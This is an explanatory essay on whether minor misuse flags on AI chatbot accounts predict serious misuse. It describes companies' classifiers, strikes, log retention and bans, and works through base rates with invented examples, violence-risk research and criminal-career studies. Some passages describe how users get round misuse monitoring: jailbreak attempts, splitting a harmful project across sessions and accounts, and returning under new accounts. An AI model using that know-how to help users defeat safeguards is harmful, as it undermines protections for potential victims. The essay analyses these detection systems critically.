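# Do minor misuse signals predict serious misuse by the same account?

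## What account-level misuse monitoring is and what it is supposed to predict

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants forbid some uses, such as fraud, harassment and help with weapons, and they scan users' messages and the models' answers for violations. Much of this scanning deals with one message at a time, using a filter that blocks an answer or lets it through. In account-level monitoring, a company judges an account by its combined activity over time. It may then warn, restrict or ban a user for a series of acts, none of which would have led to a ban on its own.

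Some acts in such a record are low-severity signals, meaning flagged acts that would do little harm by themselves, such as a refused request or a minor rule violation. Others are serious misuse, meaning use of an AI system towards grave harm, such as violence, child sexual abuse, major cybercrime or mass-casualty weapons. Whether low-severity signals predict serious misuse by the same account is an empirical question. A company does not need to answer it to ban a user for repeatedly breaking the rules. But the company is relying on a prediction when it watches an account more closely, or has the model treat it more cautiously, because of what the user might do next. The published rules of the large AI companies mix these two reasons for acting.

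### From a message to a judgement about an account

Monitoring starts with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, describes two that run in sequence. A fast classifier checks whether a message is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower reasoning model assigns the text to a risk category and determines whether the user may see the response. OpenAI tuned the system to miss little, accepting more false alarms as a result. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were actually risky. These figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, which contains a different mix of cases, but they suggest that a single flag can be weak evidence about a message and even weaker evidence about its author.

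After a filter blocks a message, the company must store the flag if it wants to learn anything about the account. OpenAI tracks the aggregate risk of each account "via strikes", which are recorded violations that count towards a penalty. It also stores written notes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a specially trained model that writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can draw on these summaries in a later, separate conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only in cases involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others.

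Other companies keep the conversations themselves for a while. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company holds prompts and outputs from the Gemini API, the interface through which developers build on its models, for 55 days to look for violations. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced 30-day retention with its model Fable 5. It gave its reason in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*: the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and a system that discards each interaction at once cannot connect them. (Eligible business customers have since received an exemption, until Anthropic finishes a version that stores the data in the customer's own cloud.)

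Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, describes the next step, pooling, more fully than most. Its algorithms score a customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. A large volume of severe content raises the score, as do repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules). *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes a related Microsoft tool that helps business customers find abusive users of their own products. The tool computes a weighted sum of each user's classifier results, then reports either every user above a threshold or the top N users. The top-N rule flags N users even when everyone has behaved well, whereas a threshold may flag nobody in a quiet month.

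Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes pooling interactions through summaries rather than a score. A model summarizes individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic uses this method to find conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation.

People review some flags, but not all. Google may send a developer's project to its staff when the project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". At Microsoft, another AI model usually checks the flags, and an employee may look when that model is not confident enough. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers assess flags for possible violence by reading the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They decide whether the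 user broke the rules, whether the user may commit violence, or whether to dismiss the flag.

The last step is action, which usually escalates in stages. OpenAI may send a warning, suspend an account temporarily or close it permanently, and the user can appeal at each stage. A warning doesn't restrict the account, but further violations can lead to closure. Google may first write to the developer to understand the use, then limit access, then suspend it, and closes accounts as a last resort for serious violations. Separately, a company may make a referral, which means reporting a user to the police or another authority on its own initiative. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

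OpenAI's cybersecurity rules show how flags on individual requests can affect a whole account. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity passes a set threshold can temporarily lose access to the most cyber-capable models; the company mentions a seven-day period. If the customer is a business with many users, the whole organisation may lose access unless it sends a "safety identifier", a code that marks which user made each request. OpenAI can then cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Under OpenAI's biology and chemistry rules, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning e-mail, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days.

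OpenAI widened the range of responses for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model from September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an account that crosses a threshold may undergo deeper automated review and sometimes manual review. OpenAI may then add monitoring, block more of the account's requests, ask the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, withdraw the advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or ban the account. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, Astra itself also refuses a broader range of security requests, including many that it would fulfil for other users.

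Under Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove the filters after a period with few or no violations.

### Severity describes content, and intent is a separate guess

A classifier grades a request as minor or grave by what the text would enable. OpenAI sorts cybersecurity requests into three levels, two of which it calls "dual use", meaning useful for both defence and attack. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual use covers things like complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning, short of actual theft or damage. Harmful actions are requests that would enable, for instance, working malware or stealing passwords from someone else's system. If a hospital's security tester and an extortionist type the same words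 into the same kind of session, the classifier has the same text to grade.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be part of responsible repair work or preparation for an attack. Companies therefore look for intent elsewhere, mostly in repetition. Microsoft's scoring, for example, counts repeated jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. Such attempts are hard to make by accident, but they only show that the person wants to get past the filter, whether to build a weapon, get an erotic story or simply enjoy succeeding.

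The severity of a request may not match the user's intent. A person planning an attack may ask for nothing worse than a train timetable, while a novelist may ask for a detailed description of a poisoning. Similarly, OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

A formal warning is also a poor proxy for a low-severity signal. OpenAI may send one for spam or attempts to bypass safety filters, but also for harassment or sexual content involving minors. A researcher who counted every warning as a low-severity signal would misclassify some serious misuse, and warnings would then seem to predict serious misuse partly because some were sent in response to it.

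### Four claims in one sentence

"Minor signals predict serious misuse" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The weakest version of the claim that minor misuse predicts serious misuse treats minor misuse as a marker, meaning that flagged accounts are riskier on average than unflagged ones, for whatever reason. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a fake payslip for Dana, who never asks again. If organised fraudsters hold a larger share of the accounts with one such refusal than of the accounts with none, the refusal is a marker, even though Dana's behaviour never escalated. To test the claim, a researcher compares the rate of serious misuse in flagged and unflagged accounts over the same period. The ratio of the two rates is the relative risk. Because serious misuse is rare, a high relative risk can go with a low positive predictive value,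 which is the share of flagged accounts that go on to serious misuse.

Escalation means that one person moves from less serious to more serious acts. For example, a user named Marek might ask in March how to guess a classmate's password, in May for a copy of a bank's login page, and in September for help with extorting a company. Establishing escalation requires dated acts by the same people, graded for seriousness by someone who does not know their order, and a check on whether later acts are more serious more often than chance would produce. A comparison of group averages cannot establish it. Many people may instead show persistence, repeating violations at about the same level. Company language can blur the two. OpenAI reserves the right to act on "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes", but the examples that follow are repeated attempts, for instance to chain software exploits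 or obtain usable biological instructions, which show only persistence unless the attempts get worse.

With accumulation, there may be nothing left to forecast because the user has already begun the serious project in pieces. For example, over three weeks Ines asks for a summary of a firm's public staff list, a polite e-mail in the style of an IT department, and a login page in the firm's colours. An office intern might make any one of these requests, but together they form a scheme to steal passwords. In its planning for cyberattacks, OpenAI treats it as a real threat that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools. OpenAI listed the same problem among the remaining risks in its earlier card and called it "under-studied". To test for accumulation, researchers could show graders the requests one by one and then all together, and count the serious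 projects that the graders recognised only when they saw the requests together. The test would need innocent accounts too, since three weeks of ordinary office requests may also look like a plot when read together. Counting strikes can miss this kind of misuse, because the count can stay at zero if each request is permissible.

Leakage, finally, means revealing to others an intent to commit an attack before committing it. Applying the term to messages sent to a chatbot stretches it a little. Suppose Tom writes to a chatbot that his former colleagues "will be sorry on Friday", and the next day, in a new conversation, asks only for their office's opening hours. The first message is minor as an act because typing it harms nobody, but the intent behind it may have been serious from the beginning. OpenAI designed its safety summaries for cases roughly like this, in which a later request looks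 harmless without the earlier one. Research on leakage often has to start from known attackers and search backwards for disclosures, which can show how often attackers leak but not how often other people write such things in anger, as a joke or for a story, and then do nothing. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal appears among future serious misusers than among everyone else.

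The claims also justify different responses. If minor flags are only a marker, they help a company decide which accounts its reviewers should read first. If misuse escalates, there may be a point at which a warning could stop the user from going further. A company worried about accumulation has reason to keep records longer and link them. For leakage, the most urgent need is for a competent person to read the message before the user acts.

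### An account is not a person

Escalation and leakage are claims about people, but companies observe accounts, which several people may use. A family or group of friends may share a login, and OpenAI tells users that sharing can itself trigger alerts for suspicious activity. An API account may carry the traffic of a business with thousands of customers. Anthropic warns API customers when violating behaviour across the entire account reaches certain thresholds, and a person in good standing can belong to an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold. Safety identifiers help distinguish between users only where developers use them. OpenAI recommends but does not require them for its biology and chemistry checks, and developers have to pass the same identifier separately to each interface and session. Some of the misuse that Anthropic has seen also involved stolen credentials of business customers,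 so the account was in a victim's name.

One person may also hold several accounts. Some people OpenAI has banned for illegal activities try to return by opening new accounts. OpenAI looks for them and may extend a ban for violence to a user's other accounts, but it lists failures to recognise returning users among its remaining risks. A person can also spread questions across ChatGPT, Claude, and a model on their own computer, where no company keeps a record.

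These mismatches between accounts and people distort measurements in opposite directions. When a banned user returns unrecognised, the data contain a flagged account that stopped misbehaving and a clean account that may later turn to serious misuse. Both make early flags look less predictive than they are. Shared accounts make them look more predictive. If fifty people use one login, the account is more likely to have both minor flags and a serious case because it has more users and more messages. The two will therefore be correlated across accounts even if no individual commits both.

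### What an ideal study would need

A study that could settle the question would define the early signal before anyone looked at the outcomes. The signal might be two refused requests of the lowest severity grade in an account's first 30 days, excluding accounts already involved in serious misuse. The researchers would then follow all accounts, or a random sample of them, for a stated period such as a year. This would give the base rate, the share of all accounts that go on to serious misuse in that period. Starting from banned accounts and working backwards would be unreliable, because almost any banned user's history contains something that looks like a warning in hindsight.

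Confirming serious misuse requires evidence from outside the system that produced the early signal, because a second flag from the same classifier may only repeat the first mistake. Better evidence would be a confirmed victim, a court record, or the judgement of investigators who did not know which accounts had early flags. Researchers would compare flagged accounts with unflagged accounts of similar age, volume of use and kind of work, so that a busy security firm is not compared with someone who asks for recipes. Where privacy rules allowed, they would also link accounts that belong to the same person.

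The companies' own measures complicate such a study. Anthropic can raise the sensitivity of its detection models for repeat violators, and Astra refuses more to accounts that OpenAI considers risky. A flagged user may therefore collect more flags for requests that would have passed unnoticed before the first. This looks like persistence, or even escalation, though the user has done nothing new. The remedy is to run one fixed classifier over all users' logs afterward, but 30 or 55 days of log retention is too short for a year of follow-up unless the company also keeps a coded record of what each account did.

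Bans raise a harder problem because once the company removes a user after a third strike, researchers can't observe what that user would have done next on the account. The missing cases are also the ones the company considered most dangerous. Researchers could address this by having the company randomly vary how soon it intervenes, but only for violations so minor that waiting would put nobody at risk.

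## Why rare harms are hard to predict from common signals

Serious misuse is rare, so even if an ideal study found that early flags go with a much higher risk of it, a company might still be unable to tell which flagged users are dangerous.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a company has 100 million accounts, and 1,000 of them turn to serious misuse within a year, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A minor signal, such as one refused request for malware, appears on 2 million accounts, including 600 of the 1,000 that later turn to serious misuse.

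| | Turn to serious misuse | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 1,999,400 | 2,000,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 97,999,600 | 98,000,000 |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

The sensitivity of a signal is the share of future serious misusers who show it, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Its specificity is the share of everyone else who do not show it, here about 98%. A reviewer looking at a flagged account needs the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged user will go on to serious misuse. Here it is 600 out of 2 million, or 1 in 3,333, even though the sensitivity and specificity both look respectable.

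Among unflagged accounts, the rate is 400 out of 98 million, or 1 in 245,000, so flagged accounts are about 73 times as likely to commit serious misuse. Even so, 99.97% of flagged accounts never will, and the company would miss 400 cases if it watched only flagged accounts.

The signal appears on 60% of future serious misusers and about 2% of everyone else, so its likelihood ratio is 30. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest when written with odds, which compare the number of cases with the number of non-cases:

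odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds before the signal are 1 to 99,999. The signal multiplies them by 30, to about 1 to 3,333, which agrees with the table. They remain tiny because they started so low.

Meehl and Rosen (1955) gave the classic account of this problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. A year earlier, Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* had used suicide to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than predicting from the base rate alone, and complained that base rates were "virtually never reported". The invented signal does badly by that standard. The company would make 1,000 mistakes if it predicted that no account would turn to serious misuse, but almost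 2 million if it predicted serious misuse for every flagged account.

*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen also noticed that colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. The same mistake is easy to make with accounts. If a company reviews its worst cases and finds that 60% had an early flag, someone may conclude that an account with an early flag has a 60% chance of serious misuse, when the chance in the example is 0.03%.

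However, the number of mistakes is too crude a measure for safety decisions, because a missed attack can be far worse than a false alarm. A weak signal may still be worth using if the company can improve it or if the response to it is mild enough.

### When more signals help

Suppose the company sends all 2 million flagged accounts to a second review, in which a stronger model or an employee reads each account's history. The review keeps 90% of the true cases and only 1% of the others, leaving 540 future serious misusers and 19,994 other users. Although the review's likelihood ratio of 90 is very high, only about 2.6% of the remaining accounts are true cases, or one for every 37 wrongly flagged users. The review also misses 60 of the 600 true cases, which brings the total missed to 460.

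A third check that performed equally well on the remaining accounts would leave 486 true cases and about 200 false ones, so about 71% would be true. Combining evidence can therefore overcome a very low base rate, but a company can multiply the likelihood ratios of separate signals only if the signals are independent given the outcome. This means that among future serious misusers, having the first signal does not change the chance of having the second, and the same is true among everyone else. The second review meets this requirement by assumption, because the example states how it performs on accounts that already have a flag. A company that had tested its review only on random accounts could not assume that it would do as well on flagged ones.

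Repeated flags from one classifier are usually not independent. If the hypothetical signal's flags were independent, a second flag would multiply the odds of serious misuse by another 30, and about 1 in 110 twice-flagged accounts would be a true case. But a crime novelist whose first scene set off the classifier will probably write more such scenes, and a security tester will keep testing. Suppose that, among users flagged once, half of the innocent ones and three-quarters of the future serious misusers get a second flag. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and about 1 in 2,200 twice-flagged accounts is a true case. Further flags for the same habit may add little information.

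A signal from a different source can be much more informative. If the payment provider reports that the owner of a flagged account paid with a stolen card, the company learns something it could not have learned from the novelist's next chapter. The two signals may still overlap, because people who commit card fraud may also ask for malware without planning anything more serious.

Vanderplas and Vanderplas, in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, argue that the base-rate problem applies only to predictions from single signs. In their example, a rule combining three yes-or-no variables picks out 70% of the true cases and no false ones when the base rate is 100 per 100,000. The logic is sound, because a rule with no false positives selects only true cases, however rare the outcome. But it is hard to establish that a rule has no false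 positives. Among the 100 million invented accounts, a rule with the same sensitivity that wrongly flagged just 1 innocent user in 100,000 would produce 1,000 false cases and 700 true ones. Such a rule could easily show no false positives in a test on a few thousand accounts.

Combining many signals has worked less well on real patients. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* followed 4,800 people consecutively admitted to a hospital for US veterans, whom the researchers had rated on most of the measures then thought to predict suicide. Many items correlated substantially with later suicides or suicide attempts. The researchers then tried to identify the individuals who would attempt or die by suicide, using single items, combined scores, and formulas that weighted several items. Every method missed many cases and produced too many false positives to be usable.

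### Where prediction becomes workable

The same evidence is much more useful when the outcome is more common. The next table keeps the invented likelihood ratios of 30 for the flag and 90 for the review and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | True cases among flagged accounts | True cases among accounts that also pass review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 21% |
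| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9% | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 99.7% |

If a company uses the flag alone, most flagged accounts are true cases only when the base rate is above about 1 in 31. If it also uses the review, a base rate of 1 in 2,700 is enough. The company can raise the base rate by predicting over five years instead of one, by predicting any further violation instead of grave harm (though that is a less important question), or by limiting the prediction to a riskier group, such as accounts that have asked for working attack code.

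A signal that picks out a riskier group can still flag mostly harmless cases when the harm is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this in a related problem, detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). One detector had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.879, which means it had an 87.9% chance of scoring a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless run, compared with 50% for guessing. When its threshold was set to catch about 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were true if attacks made up 2% of runs, and only 0.4% were true if attacks made up 0.1%.

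The detector also raised more false alerts on "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. It flagged 38.7% of them, compared with 11.8% of ordinary runs. With attacks still at 2% of runs, 11.7% of its alerts were true when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% were true when all of them were hard negatives. Something similar probably happens when a company looks only at people who ask about attack code. The base rate rises, but the innocent people in that group are largely security professionals and students, whose requests resemble an attacker's, so the likelihood ratio falls.

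Some detectors did better, and more than half of one detector's alerts were correct at the 2% attack rate. But they all detected attacks in the run being checked. Predicting what a person will do over the next year should be harder.

### How well violence-risk tools predict

Psychiatrists and courts have been predicting violence for decades, with far more information than a flag on an account provides. Professionals fill in structured questionnaires about a person's past offences, diagnoses and circumstances, often over many hours. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of nine widely used tools, covering 24,847 people in 13 countries, with an average follow-up of about four years.

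The tools for predicting violence had a median AUC of 0.72. They rated 92% of the people who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of those who did not. These two rates imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. Of the people rated moderate or high risk, 41% became violent, compared with a median base rate of 32% in the samples. For the invented accounts, a likelihood ratio of 1.4 would raise the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 70,000.

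Fazel and colleagues expected predictive values to be even lower where violence is rarer, as in general psychiatry. They concluded that the tools could roughly sort people into groups but were not safe to use for deciding an individual's future. They found low-risk results more dependable, since 91% of people rated low risk did not become violent. The matching figure for accounts would give a company little reassurance, because in the invented example 99.9996% of unflagged accounts avoid serious misuse, compared with 99.999% of all accounts.

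Later research found similar results. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. For the four tools with enough good-sized independent tests, pooled AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* reports AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger independent studies. *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* refers to a "glass ceiling" on AUC values in this field.

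One of the best-known tools has twenty items, ten of them about the person's history. Ogonah and colleagues also found that those ten items alone did about as well as the full tool, with a pooled AUC of 0.72 against 0.69, so the items on current condition and future circumstances brought no visible gain. They rated 49 of the 50 studies in their review as being at high risk of bias, and only nine studies reported measures such as sensitivity and specificity.

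*Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called FoVOx on 767 patients whom Swedish forensic services had fully discharged. The AUC for a violent offence within two years was 0.71. With the threshold for high risk set at a predicted risk of 5%, the tool identified 90% of those who reoffended but also flagged 65% of those who did not. Raising the threshold to 20% reduced these figures to 22% and 7%. Most patients had low predicted risks, so a substantial share of the violence came from the lower-risk groups. Similarly, 400 of the 1,000 serious cases in the invented example came from unflagged accounts.

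Sivak and colleagues then built a new version that used more clinical information, including whether the patient was taking the antipsychotic drug clozapine. Its AUC was 0.77, but they measured this on the same patients they used to build it, which tends to inflate the score. On a related measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk, the new version scored 0.72 after a correction for this inflation, compared with 0.69 for the old version in its test. New kinds of information can therefore help, but the gain here was modest.

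The tools' accuracy is hard to judge because most of the studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed counted only new charges or convictions, so a correct prediction of violence that never reached a court looks like a false alarm. The same happens if staff supervise high-risk patients more closely and prevent the violence that the tool predicted. Seena Fazel, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, co-wrote the 2012 and 2023 reviews and the Swedish study, and also helped to develop FoVOx.

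None of these studies tested AI accounts. A chat log might contain better evidence than a questionnaire, such as a named victim and a date, and a company could then make more accurate predictions than those in these studies. There is no obvious reason to expect the same from a single refused request.

### When a weak prediction is enough to act

Whether a probability of 1 in 3,333 justifies acting depends on what the company would do and what it hopes to prevent. Let p be the probability that an account will turn to serious misuse, and H the harm that would follow. Let e be the share of that harm that the action would prevent, and C the cost to a user whom the company has wrongly flagged. The action has an expected benefit of p × e × H, since it prevents something only if the user would have gone on to serious misuse. Its expected cost is (1 − p) × C, since with probability 1 − p it falls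 on someone harmless. The company should act if

p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × e × H gives an equivalent rule, which is to act if the odds of serious misuse exceed C ÷ (e × H). The odds come from Bayes' rule, and the threshold depends only on the stakes and on how well the action works. The rule works only if harm and cost can be measured on one scale. It also leaves out staff time, which the company can add to the cost side.

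To compare responses, suppose again with invented numbers that a harmless user suffers one unit of harm when someone reads their conversations, 500 units from a ban, and 20,000 from a police report. An average case of serious misuse does 100,000 units of harm. Suppose also that a ban prevents half of the harm from serious misuse, because some banned users return or go to another company, and that a police report prevents 80%.

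Reviewing accounts as in the earlier example and banning those that fail catches 90% of true cases and so prevents 45% of the harm. Each harmless user loses 1 unit from the intrusion and an average of 5 more from the 1% chance of a ban.

| Action | C | e | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, then ban those who fail | 6 | 0.45 | about 1 in 7,500 |
| Immediate ban | 500 | 0.5 | about 1 in 100 |
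| Police report | 20,000 | 0.8 | 1 in 5 |

An unflagged account has a 1 in 245,000 chance of serious misuse, which is too low to justify even a review. A flagged account's chance is 1 in 3,333, which is enough for a review but far too low for a ban. Banning all 2 million flagged users would prevent 30 million units of harm but impose about 1 billion on harmless people. After the review, the probability is about 1 in 38, which is enough for a ban but not for a police report. One more independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, perhaps a message naming a target, would raise it to about 21%, just above the 20% required for a report.

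Different numbers would change these thresholds, but their order would stay the same as long as the harsher action hurts innocent people much more and prevents only somewhat more harm. Ogonah and colleagues don't use the formula, but they make a similar point that the balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on the severity of the outcome and the type of intervention.

e may be lower than a company hopes, since a prediction prevents harm only if the response to it works. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* summarises a review of 12 studies that tested whether using risk tools reduced violence or other offending among patients and offenders. Seven found no effect, four found a decrease, and one had mixed results.

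A common reply to the base-rate problem is that some harms are so large that even a tiny probability justifies drastic action. Fazel and colleagues mention a version of this argument, that because violence endangers other people, low positive predictive values may matter less than the ability to identify those who are not at risk. The formula partly supports this reply. If H is a thousand times larger, at 100 million units, a report to the police is justified at a probability of about 1 in 4,000. The probability for a flagged account is 1 in 3,333, so the company should then report all 2 million flagged users.

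But that conclusion combines the larger harm with a probability of 1 in 3,333, which covers every kind of serious misuse. Only 1 in 1,000 of those cases might cause harm on the larger scale. If the flag is no better at finding those cases than the rest, the probability for a flagged account is about 1 in 3.3 million. This thousandfold drop in probability cancels the thousandfold increase in harm, so the expected benefit of a police report remains 24 units, far below the 20,000 needed to justify it. The benefit would also fall sharply if the police could investigate only 2,000 of 2 million reports, because e would then be about a thousand times smaller.

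The reply is stronger when the response is less burdensome or the signal is more specific. Reviewing flagged accounts is still worthwhile at these stakes, since the expected benefit is about 13 units and the cost is 6. If a company had good reason to estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular user would carry out a mass-casualty attack, the formula would favour calling the police, even though the user would almost certainly be harmless.

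Such a probability is very hard to check. If a company followed 12,000 similar accounts for a year and saw no attack, the upper 95% confidence limit on the attack rate would still be about 1 in 4,000, the rate at which a police report begins to be justified. So for the gravest harms, the company has to rely on expert judgement to estimate p, and an estimate ten times too high or too low can reverse the decision.

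## What studies of criminal careers show about escalation

Criminologists have spent decades studying how people move between minor and serious crimes, often using official records that cover half a lifetime. Their work is the longest-running test of the idea that minor offenders tend to progress to serious crimes. None of it concerns AI accounts, but a study of accounts would face most of the same difficulties.

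### Why people expect escalation

Researchers use "criminal career" to mean the sequence of crimes that one person commits, even if it consists of only two thefts. *The Criminal Career* (Kyvsgaard, 2002), a study of 45,000 Danish offenders, describes why many people assume that such careers become more serious. Murderers often have a long list of lesser crimes behind them, so the murder looks like the end of a progression. Clifford Shaw's *Brothers in Crime* (1938) also portrayed crime as a process of rising seriousness. And when researchers ask children about their own offending, they find that early careers consist mostly of petty acts, and that the children with the most experience often go on to more serious ones.

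All of this could be true even if escalation were uncommon. A murderer's record of petty crimes doesn't show how many people with the same record never killed anyone. And because most offences are petty, a career is likely to start with a petty one even if its offences come in random order.

The opposing view is that most offenders stop early, and that those who continue commit different kinds of crime, such as stealing one month and fighting the next, with no trend towards more serious ones.

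The best-known evidence on who keeps offending comes from *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), in which Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin traced the police records of 9,945 boys who were born in 1945 and grew up in Philadelphia. About 35% of the boys had at least one recorded offence before they turned 18, and nearly half of those had only one. The 627 boys with five or more made up 6% of the cohort and committed just over half of its recorded offences.

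This concentration can make minor offences look like a path to serious crime even when nobody is escalating. Suppose that 2% of all offences are grave, no matter who commits them or when. A person who commits one offence then has a 2% chance of committing a grave one, while a person who commits twenty has a 33% chance. If the second person does commit a grave offence, several petty ones will usually come before it. A petty record would therefore predict serious crime, even though a person's twentieth offence is no more likely to be grave than the first. Heavy users of a chatbot who often break its rules could produce the same pattern.

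In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued that low self-control explains both minor and serious offending. They held that people differ in self-control from childhood and that these differences remain fairly stable for life. A person with little self-control takes easy, immediate rewards, and opportunity largely determines whether the result is shoplifting, drunk driving or an assault. If they are right, petty theft predicts robbery because the same trait produces both, and preventing the theft would not prevent the robbery.

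Labelling theory implies that punishing a minor offence might contribute to a worse one. Liu (2012), in *Statistical Modelling of Escalation in Crime Seriousness*, reviews this older tradition, which includes the sociologists Edwin Lemert and Howard Becker. They thought a conviction could make it harder to find work, push a person towards other offenders and change how that person sees himself. The evidence is mixed. Liu cites research in which a conviction made repeat domestic violence less likely, and another study in which it made repeat drunk driving more likely.

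### Measuring whether crimes get worse

Many researchers have tested for escalation by comparing each arrest or conviction with the next. They rank types of crime by seriousness, then count how many people move from each type to each other type. Counting upward moves is not enough, because a shoplifter has little room to commit anything milder and a robber has little room to commit anything worse. Alfred Blumstein and colleagues therefore proposed an index in 1988 that allows for this. For each type of crime, it is

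(O − E) ÷ |M − E|

where O is the share of people who move from that type to a more serious one, and E is the share who would do so if the next crime had nothing to do with the last. M is the share who switch to any other type if O is larger than E, and zero if it is not. A positive result means more upward movement than expected.

Suppose 20% of burglars are next arrested for something worse than burglary, 15% of all next arrests are for something worse than burglary, and 60% of burglars switch to another type of crime. The index is (0.20 − 0.15) ÷ (0.60 − 0.15), or about 0.11, which is slight escalation. Blumstein and colleagues also calculated an equivalent index for moves to less serious crimes. They applied the method to adults arrested in Detroit and the rest of southern Michigan between 1974 and 1977, and found no evidence of movement in either direction. Chester Britt reanalysed these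 data in 1996 with a model that allowed formal statistical tests, and found no strong evidence of escalation.

Other researchers reached conflicting conclusions. According to Liu's review, some studies of juveniles found escalation, some studies of adults found the reverse, and several found neither. Marc Le Blanc and Marcel Fréchette reported in 1989 that offenders passed through five stages of increasing seriousness between the ages of 10 and 25. Reviewers have also disagreed about what one study of juveniles, by Dean Rojek and Maynard Erikson, found. An influential review counted it as evidence of escalation, but according to Liu, Rojek and Erikson's own test found none.

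Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure seriousness. Kyvsgaard graded offences by the maximum sentence the law allowed or by the penalty the court imposed. Courts tend to punish repeat offenders more harshly, so under the second measure a thief who keeps stealing similar things may appear to escalate because the sentences get longer. Liu rejects another scale as circular because its designers ranked crimes partly by assuming that people commit the less serious ones first.

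Liu, Francis and Soothill (2011), in *A Longitudinal Study of Escalation in Crime Seriousness*, proposed that earlier researchers had mixed up two processes, one linked to age and the other to experience of the justice system. They studied people born in 1953 with convictions in England and Wales, and followed their records to 1999. As Francis, Liu and Soothill (2009), in *The study of escalation in criminal careers*, explain, the team scored each type of offence from 0 to 10 using sentencing data. Each offender thus had a sequence of scores, one for each conviction. In simplified form, their model was

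seriousness = starting level + b × number of convictions so far − a × age + personal deviation + chance

Liu and colleagues found that the seriousness of offences rose with the number of convictions and fell with age. Their model included a separate term for each person, to account for some people committing graver crimes than others throughout their careers. It also adjusted for sex and the number of offences dealt with at each conviction.

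Whether a person's crimes get worse therefore depends on how often they are convicted. If both effects are constant, so that each conviction adds *b* points and each year of age removes *a* points, someone with *r* convictions a year changes by *r* × *b* − *a* points a year. This is positive only if *r* is greater than *a* ÷ *b*. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.1. A man with one conviction a year then keeps committing equally serious crimes, a man with three a year commits increasingly serious ones, and a man with one every three years commits less serious ones over time. This could explain why some researchers found escalation among teenagers with frequent arrests while others found a decline among adults.

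The finding fits labelling theory, but it does not show that convictions cause escalation. People with more convictions also tend to have committed more crimes, and so to have had more practice and met more offenders. Liu's analysis covers only people with at least two convictions, so it cannot show how many petty offenders stop after their first conviction.

A single average path may also hide different kinds of offender. Francis and Liu (2015), in *Modelling escalation in crime seriousness*, looked for such groups with a growth mixture model. The model assumes that the population contains a few groups, each with its own average path, and allows individuals to vary around their group's path. A model with three groups fitted best. In the largest group, seriousness again rose with the number of convictions and fell with age. In the other two, seriousness changed more sharply with age, and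 the number of convictions had no significant effect.

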